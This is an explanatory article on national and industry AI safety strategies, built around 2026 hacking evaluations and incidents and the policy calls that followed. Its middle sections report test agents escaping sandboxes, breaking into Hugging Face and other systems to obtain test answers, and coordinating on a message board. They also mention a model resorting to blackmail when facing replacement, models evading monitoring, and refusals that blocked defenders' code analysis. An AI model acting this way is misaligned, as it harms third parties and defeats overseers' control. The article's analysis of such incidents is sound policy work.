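# National and industry strategies for AI safety: why people call for them and what they contain

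## What is a strategy for AI safety?

A strategy for AI safety is a plan, usually a government's or a company's, for preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It states a problem, sets goals, and specifies measures, responsibilities, resources and dates. The harm may come from an accident, from a person who misuses a system, or from a system that acts against its operators' intentions. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can write software can also write malicious software, and its developers cannot fully predict which abilities will emerge from training.

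### How developers build, test and release a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages, which overlap in practice. In the first, developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out some harmful or private material. Filtering is the earliest safety measure available, since a model cannot easily reproduce dangerous knowledge that was never in its training data.

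The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a plan for frontier models has to cover only a few companies. Protection against theft also has to begin at this stage, because anyone who copies the weights has the trained model.

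In post-training, developers turn this rough "base model" into a useful one. They reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct calculation or a working program, and penalise the rest. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. An evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, may lead to more training, extra safeguards or a decision to hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models have become better at distinguishing the two settings.

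The fourth stage, system integration, joins the model to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Developers can also build an agent by connecting a model to tools and letting it pursue a goal over many steps.

Deployment, or putting a system to use, can be internal or external. When companies use models internally, outsiders see little of what happens. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A rule that applied only from public release would have taken effect too late in that case.

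Developers release models externally in two main ways. With closed weights, customers use the model through the developer's own service, so the developer can watch for abuse, correct faults and cut people off. With open weights, anyone can download the model, which greatly benefits researchers and small firms but also makes the safeguards easier to remove. Monitoring after deployment, the last stage, is much weaker for open models, because the developer can gather feedback and publish a better version but can't recall copies of the old one.

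### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or a system acting against its operators' intentions. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, and protecting others from attacks made with AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that may drive safely under normal conditions but still be open to remote hacking. Such a car is safe but insecure, and if an attacker takes control and crashes it, the security breach has caused a safety failure.

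Misuse falls under both definitions, and researchers disagree about where to put it. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. They use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, so a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code is a security problem. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, instead distinguish the two by what needs protecting, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from attackers.

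The difference between safety and security affects how people judge the same event. Suppose a user gets round a chatbot's safeguards and obtains instructions for a bomb, but the instructions are too naive to work. Someone concerned with safety may not worry, since the world is no more dangerous than before. Someone concerned with security sees a broken safeguard, which will matter more once the model can give more accurate instructions. Safety and security also call for different testing methods. Qi and colleagues observe that a fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. A testing programme that relies on average failure rates can therefore give a fair estimate of the risk of accidents but miss the risk of attacks.

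Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, starts from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, with society's values determining what is tolerable. Security, in the sense common in computing, means enforcing a policy that the system's owner has written. By these definitions, most of what AI companies call safety is security, because the company sets the limits on its model's behavior and then checks whether the model stays within them. This meaning of "security" is much broader than protection against theft and hacking, since a model that deceives its own developer would count as a security failure. But any strategy, whether it is called a safety or a security strategy, has to establish who decides how much risk is acceptable.

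Loose wording can also leave gaps in policy. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume these will include defence against attackers. Officials who use "safety" more narrowly, as nuclear regulators do, then write rules that cover only accidents, and nobody notices the omission.

On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's concerns as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and explicitly excludes bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start.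 The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from a critical research group, treats the move as a turn towards defence and national security. These accounts are compatible, because tests for dangerous weapons knowledge could carry on as before, while anyone who had hoped for tests of discriminatory systems learned that there would be none. For Lin and colleagues, however, a medical AI with built-in bias is a plain example of an unsafe system.

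The United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Terrill (2026) reports, in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, that by November 2026 the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre had been renamed again to match. Its task still counts as safety work by the definition above. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, describes that task as voluntary testing for "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks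 and chemical weapons.

### What people call a strategy

The term "strategy for AI safety" covers four kinds of document. The oldest is the general national AI strategy, which is mainly about research, skills and economic growth and has a chapter on safety. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower", is an example. Its third part concerns governance, and in the printed version's contents list the passage on risk, safety and long-term development starts on page 60, two pages before the "next steps". Such a document may be a good AI strategy but contain little strategy for AI safety.

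A national security strategy for AI starts instead with rival states and attackers, so it does not naturally cover accidents that no adversary causes. *After Mythos* is a proposal of this type from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It recommends that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, help AI developers and data centres detect threats to their model weights, on a voluntary basis. It also recommends that intelligence agencies track how close China's developers are to the American frontier.

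Other plans cover only frontier models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, covers cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The narrow scope is attractive in practice because it leaves thousands of ordinary users of AI alone, but it offers little to someone wrongly refused a loan because of a mediocre model.

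The last kind of strategy is the company safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards each requires. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, protection of model weights, and limits on deployment. A framework governs only the firm that publishes it. Publishing one is no longer always voluntary, because California requires large frontier developers to do so. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match Californian and European rules.

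### One measure in five forms

The same measure can appear in a principle, a guideline, a technical standard, a law or a strategy, with very different effects. This table uses testing before release as an example, with wording invented for illustration.

| Form | Testing before release, in that form | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI systems should be tested before people rely on them. | Nobody in particular |
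| Guideline | Testers should try to defeat a model's safeguards and should record how hard they tried. | Whoever chooses to |
| Technical standard | A conforming test makes at least 500 attempts per task and reports the success rate with its margin of error. | Anyone who claims to meet the standard |
| Law | No developer may release a frontier model without testing it. The penalty is a fine. | Every developer within the law's scope |
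| Strategy | To find dangerous abilities before the public does, the national institute will test every frontier model before release from next January, with 60 staff and a budget of $40 million. | The institute |

Real documents mix these forms. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), known as Executive Order 14110, opens its list of policies with the principle that AI must be safe and secure, which requires ways to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". Two sections later, it gives the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for flaws. The named official and deadline turn the principle into part of a plan, but developers would not have to follow the guidelines.

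NIST has continued to write guidelines since then. Its draft NIST AI 800-2 contains voluntary practices for technical staff who run automated benchmark tests. Standards are harder to produce because many parties must first agree on a method. In another document, NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where AI most urgently needs standards.

The European Union's AI Act is a law. As Singhal summarises it, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. A legislature can create such a duty faster than engineers can settle what a good test consists of, and until they do, a company may satisfy the letter of the law with a weak one. None of these forms is enough to make a strategy. A strategy may use all of them, and its particular contribution is to say what the testing is for, who will do it, with what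 money and by when. (How far a plan must go to count as comprehensive is a further matter.)

### History to 2024

Britain's AI strategy of September 2021 followed a 2018 agreement between the government and the AI industry, worth nearly £1 billion. According to the OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, the strategy aimed to invest in the long-term needs of the field, spread the benefits across sectors and regions, and get governance right. The government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence that did not share human aims, and it asked its Office for AI to coordinate an assessment. The OECD lists a responsible ministry but has no budget information. It also records that the strategy has been evaluated, but the results are not public.

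In 2023 attention moved to frontier models. Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April. In July leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, which were public promises with no legal penalty of their own for breaking them. In October, before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, OpenAI (2023) described its progress on those promises and announced that it was developing its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. After the summit, in November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government-backed body of its kind in the world, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

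President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its eight guiding principles covered areas including safety and security, workers' rights, privacy and competition. The order also defined the models that worried officials most, which it called "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards, such as a filter. The United States also set up its own AI Safety Institute at NIST. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before the model was deployed.

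The order gave far more instructions to federal agencies than to companies. It rested on the president's authority, so the next president could cancel it without asking Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, but the institute continued under other names.

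## How do security findings lead to calls for a strategy?

After cancelling Executive Order 14110, the Trump administration left AI companies largely alone. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) dates the change in this approach to April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Researchers, campaigners and senators took these events as reasons for a national strategy. They feared different things, but their arguments have much the same structure.

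### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

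The evidence for a leap in AI models' skills is much better for exploiting vulnerabilities than for finding them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models the same flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

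The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete one before April 2025. The institute also tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

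In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the available public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and places the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. Across 21 well-known organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a code library that other AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's announcement was therefore more than marketing, although a total of "thousands" of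 flaws partly reflects how much effort went into the search.

### The July incident at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that protect the public version. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet, but they reached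 it anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

The scale became clear in August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, collaborated on a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

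Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The agents also took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. OpenAI's earlier updates mention four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

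The agents gained nothing from this. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but some kept looking because they had read that the published version of the test also checked the method. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what those signs meant.

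### Similar cases at other companies and testers

After reviewing its own tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents at the end of July. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left three models connected to the internet during routine security tests. The models stole login credentials, uploaded malware to real code repositories and scanned the internet for insecure systems. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Meta disclosed a similar attack by one of its own models within days. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also names the Chinese developer Moonshot, but software wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence on its own.

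Independent testers also had accidents, and OpenAI (2026) described two in August. In one, the AI Security Institute began a test on 25 July with internet access switched on, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute told the agents which simulated networks to attack but gave them no explicit rules for using the internet. On 28 July it noticed activity outside the permitted limits and contained it within about an hour. It later counted 19 such events, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models.

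The other accident was at Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers. A configuration mistake had connected an exercise to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. This is much weaker evidence about loss of control than the Hugging Face accident, because the testers had given the model that name to attack.

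### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

One finding came too late to influence the calls described below. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards earlier than they had intended, in the first half of 2027.

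The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This makes the announcement hard to dismiss as publicity. But outsiders cannot judge how much the discovery matters until the companies or governments name the algorithms.

### The calls for a strategy

Two think tanks published plans in May, when Mythos was the main evidence. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, published *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood wanted the government to understand what AI can do, keep the American lead, deny advanced AI to adversaries, and prepare for attacks with cyber or biological weapons made with AI's help. The paper doesn't specify which agency should do what, by when or with how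 much money. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was far more specific. It named the responsible agencies for most of its ten recommendations and asked for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre. It also proposed a reserve of security-cleared experts the government could call on in a crisis.

The July incident led campaigners to call for federal action. On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Trump in which 15 signatories asked for an investigation with independent auditors, followed by clear federal rules (ARI, 2026). On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, calling for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further (letter also available from ARI, 2026).

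In October two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They asked for a national response that combined standards, testing, audits and defensive uses of AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. This would include enough money and expertise for the testing centre, by then called CAISSI, and independent tests by the Department of Energy's laboratories and qualified private firms. The committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* describes an earlier hearing where Cantwell argued that federal experts, including those in biological and nuclear security, should lead the testing of frontier models.

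*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is based on expert opinion rather than an incident. The team, from Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. More than 20 contributors scored areas of work, producing one list of the ten most important and another of the ten most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance but outside the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a public collection of security guidance ranked first. Systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, which makes them a safer choice for a government with little money to spend.

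The paper opens with a long disclosure of conflicts of interest. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing agents. The authors acknowledge that several recommendations could expand the market for these companies' services. Those recommendations cover five of the ten areas ranked most important, including audits of AI companies and permission systems for agents. RAND asked independent reviewers, who had read the disclosure, to check whether the method favoured results that would benefit the companies. Neither company would obviously benefit from the two top-ranked areas. Still, the rankings reflect the judgement of a small group, some of whom may have similar interests.

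### The argument in four steps

Most of these calls share an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Finding.** A test or an incident has revealed a dangerous ability or a failure of control.
2. **Generality.** The problem extends to other models, other companies or other kinds of danger.
3. **Responsibility.** Nobody has both the duty and the power to deal with it.
4. **Demands.** The government should therefore adopt a list of measures.

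The July letter to Trump shows how a security finding can lead to policy demands. Its signatories begin with the breach at Hugging Face, then generalise from it by citing Mythos and a 2025 test in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. They complain that the government has a limited view of what frontier models can do and no clear process for judging the danger. They end by calling for an investigation and rules on transparency, testing and release. A reader can accept the finding and still reject the demands, so each step needs its own evidence.

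### Do tests with reduced safeguards count?

Critics of the findings point to the conditions of the tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes that the publicly available versions have stronger safeguards than the models behind the Hugging Face breach. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

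The objection is sound for ordinary users, since the July incident is not evidence that ChatGPT is likely to attack a company while helping with a spreadsheet. But the attack came from a test, and the safeguards on the public version did not protect Hugging Face from it. Developers will keep running such tests with reduced safeguards, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to do so.

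A hundredfold reduction may also leave many cases. If, for example, a model misbehaved in one run out of ten without safeguards and one out of a thousand with them, a million runs with safeguards would still produce a thousand cases. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so the result without safeguards is more relevant to those models.

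The reduced safeguards do affect which conclusions the evidence supports. The British institute told Mythos Preview to attack a simulated network, so its results show the model's ability, not how often it would attack anyone unprompted. The Hugging Face incident is evidence about conduct, since OpenAI had asked its models to solve hacking tasks and they broke into a real company to get the answers. Calls for a strategy often treat ability and conduct as one trend. They may be related, but a strategy has to address them separately. For example, a company can limit who uses a skilled hacking model, but that does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company.

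Kahn and Forlini also describe the suspicion that AI companies advertise their products by warning about them. This was a reasonable concern about Mythos until outsiders tested it. There is little reason to suspect the same of the July incident, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before knowing that OpenAI was involved.

### One company's flaw or a general problem?

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. They attribute it to an unusual test of an unreleased model and expect later incidents to be less severe. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher who spoke to Kahn and Forlini, strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's test laboratory. On that view, the sensible response is to fix the laboratory, and a national plan would be disproportionate.

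The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute are strong evidence that the incident was not a one-off. The cases are not fully independent, though. Irregular told OpenAI that the same faulty environment had produced related incidents with other companies' models, so one tester's mistake can appear in several developers' records. In several cases, somebody had also left open internet access on, by choice or by accident. Together, the cases show that models from several developers may attack real systems during hacking tests if they can reach them. This is a serious general problem, but a narrower one than many of the letters describe.

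Some of the wider claims rest on different evidence. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, signed by the consumer group Public Citizen and others, rejects the idea of an "isolated anomaly" and cites people who used Anthropic's Claude models in a hacking campaign. Those people misused the models, whereas OpenAI's models acted against their operator's intentions. Both problems deserve attention, but a case of misuse does not show that loss of control is more common.

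IAPS and Mahmood extend the argument to biological weapons. This is a forecast, since none of the 2026 incidents described above involved biology. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that hacking ability emerged as companies trained models to write software, so training models for biological research may produce the ability to design pathogens. The analogy is plausible, although testing on software is much easier than testing on living organisms.

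The speed at which an ability spreads also matters because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. Mahmood says open-weight systems take three months on average to catch up with the frontier. IAPS puts China's developers seven to eight months behind it. The two estimates measure different things, but a government that relied on the first would expect to have less than half as much time to repair its software.

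### The "tens of thousands of incidents"

In their October letter, Cantwell and Rounds made the boldest claim about how widespread the problem is. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions.

The figure appears to come from the article by Mills, published on 26 September. Its unnamed sources defined an incident broadly, as any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, as well as tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. On the same day, the AI critic Gary Marcus repeated the number in a post titled *AI agent incident toll has risen to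 tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). The word "toll" usually refers to casualties, though Marcus did quote the statement that most cases had caused no known harm. The senators' sentence, as the committee published it, includes neither that statement nor any mention of provoked tests.

A total also means little without the number of runs. Mills's sources said Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could not complete the task without leaving, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

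The senators were right that the companies had many cases to examine. The number of cases is good evidence that misbehaviour is frequent enough to need constant monitoring, but not of how much damage AI has done. The specific cases Mills lists are more useful for judging damage. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company had seen.

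### Was nobody responsible?

According to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), the July incident would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Peter Wallich, a former member of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover models that companies use internally. Before the incident, IAPS had noticed that CAISI's agreements with developers seemed to cover only models on their way to public release, so the most powerful models inside a company could go without any outside testing.

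OpenAI had some responsibility because, as Public Citizen and its co-signatories point out, it chose the test, reduced the safeguards and built the environment. Ordinary law also applies to AI companies, and Marcus suspected that some of the incidents were illegal under American computer crime law. The federal government had also acted on frontier models in June, first with a voluntary testing scheme and then with temporary export controls on Anthropic's models.

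It would be more accurate to claim only that no outside body had a right to hear about the early warning signs in May, or a clear duty to check the test environment before the run began. Responsibility was also unclear inside OpenAI, where one team's observations did not reach the leaders who needed them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who may stop a run. Writing these rules was the company's own job, and a national strategy could at most require it to do so and check that it did.

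### From a finding to a list of demands

One of the demands, government testing before public release, would not have covered the research model at the centre of the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue more generally that controls on release fail to address some of the most serious future risks, which may come from internal use. The September letter addresses this by calling for examination before internal as well as external deployment. Even that might have come too late, since agents were already reaching the internet during training in May. Compulsory incident reports could have alerted others at that stage, if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing.

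OpenAI's monitoring would probably have done more than any of the measures in the letters if it had covered the test. This supports the people who want a repair, but a repair at one company does not automatically reach others. The AI Security Institute began its own test with internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute then started to build stricter network controls and live monitoring. A faster exchange of warnings between developers and testers might have prompted it to start earlier.

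Competition can also leave too little time for careful work. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have only five days. A developer that allows more time on its own may fall behind its rivals, so a rule for all developers has some advantage over separate fixes by each company.

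Another reply, from Leicht and Phillips-Robins, is that later dangers will be harder to handle without preparation. Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because a few weeks of early access may have been enough for software companies to repair their products. Developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer. Some decisions, such as releasing an open model or exporting chips, cannot be reversed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are equally worried that a government might panic. Without civilian expertise and agreed tests, they argue, officials may fall back on bans or leave decisions to intelligence agencies that work in secret. A developer that expects such treatment may hesitate to report what it has found. Their argument supports preparation in several areas more than it supports any particular list of rules.

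People can call for opposite policies in response to the same facts. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, American models refused to analyse the hostile code because the request resembled an attack, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that can compete with China's. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models, and said they would then owe the public a defence against cyberattacks. This disagreement depends on whether open models with advanced hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers, which the incident cannot settle.

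### National security, consumer protection and extinction

Mahmood sees AI mainly as a matter of national security. The chief dangers are hostile states, terrorists and criminals who obtain advanced models, so Mahmood calls for tighter export controls, protection against theft, and tools to track and possibly disable dangerous foreign projects. Mahmood also wants faster adoption and less regulation of AI infrastructure, because a country that falls behind would be less secure. The paper contains little more than a sentence on accidents, which mentions "large-scale malfunction", and it explicitly rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism". A government could carry out most of this plan without changing the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack, since no adversary was involved.

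The national security framing can be broader. IAPS uses it but also wants CAISI to test for loss of control. A group of senators combined security with commercial interests in a letter to the administration on 4 August. In the extract published by Senator Warner's office (2026), they argued that a clear public framework would give industry and allies confidence in American AI. Companies that dislike regulation may accept this argument more readily, because unpredictable White House decisions are bad for business too.

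Public Citizen and its allies see the problem as closer to an unsafe product. A company takes a risk for its own benefit, and the public or another business suffers the consequences. They therefore ask for legal duties and accountability, and regard voluntary schemes as inadequate even when they work well. The September coalition included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, and its letter accused AI companies of releasing products that endanger users. For the same reason, the signatories want to preserve state laws, so that states can protect their residents if Congress is slow or passes a weak law.

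The third framing appears in the same letter, whose signatories wrote that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose "plausibly existential" risks to humanity. The summer's incidents show that agents can cooperate and break rules in pursuit of a test score, compromising limited private data and creating a good deal of repair work. Concluding from these incidents that AI could cause human extinction requires further premises about how capable future systems will be and whether people could still stop them. Many researchers defend those premises, but the signatories do not argue for them in the letter.

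Someone who saw extinction as the main danger would normally ask for more than audits and standards, such as slower development or an international agreement, since one country's rules cannot protect it from a system built elsewhere. Mills reports that leading AI executives called for a slowdown after the summer's incidents, and Representative Greg Casar wanted international cooperation as well as mandatory testing. The September letter calls for neither a slowdown nor international cooperation. Its signatories range from Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Institute for Family Studies, and binding standards are probably the most that such a broad coalition could agree on.

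The framings also lead to different views on secrecy. IAPS would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for information about AI risks and have it pass warnings to other agencies and industry. The September coalition wants transparent evaluations because it does not trust companies to report on themselves. In July, publication gave other developers a reason to search their own records. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI informed the government first and withheld the details, because publishing them could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable cryptography.

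## How would standards, testing and audits work?

Most of the American proposals from the second half of 2026 include binding standards, independent tests and audits that are meant to work together. One party decides how dangerous a model is, another checks that the safeguards match the danger, and a company that fails the check loses money or permission. The proposals differ mainly on who makes these decisions and what happens after a bad result.

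### Hazard levels

A hazard level is a grade of danger with a fixed set of safeguards attached. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a scale of hazard levels on 17 November 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In his plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), he objects that each developer now decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Without a common scale, he argues, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts find it harder to decide who is liable.

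Kelly would have several government bodies write the scale together: NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan for putting it into practice. The framework names no agency to lead this group or settle its disagreements, and it leaves the agencies to decide how many levels the scale has and what evidence puts a model in each.

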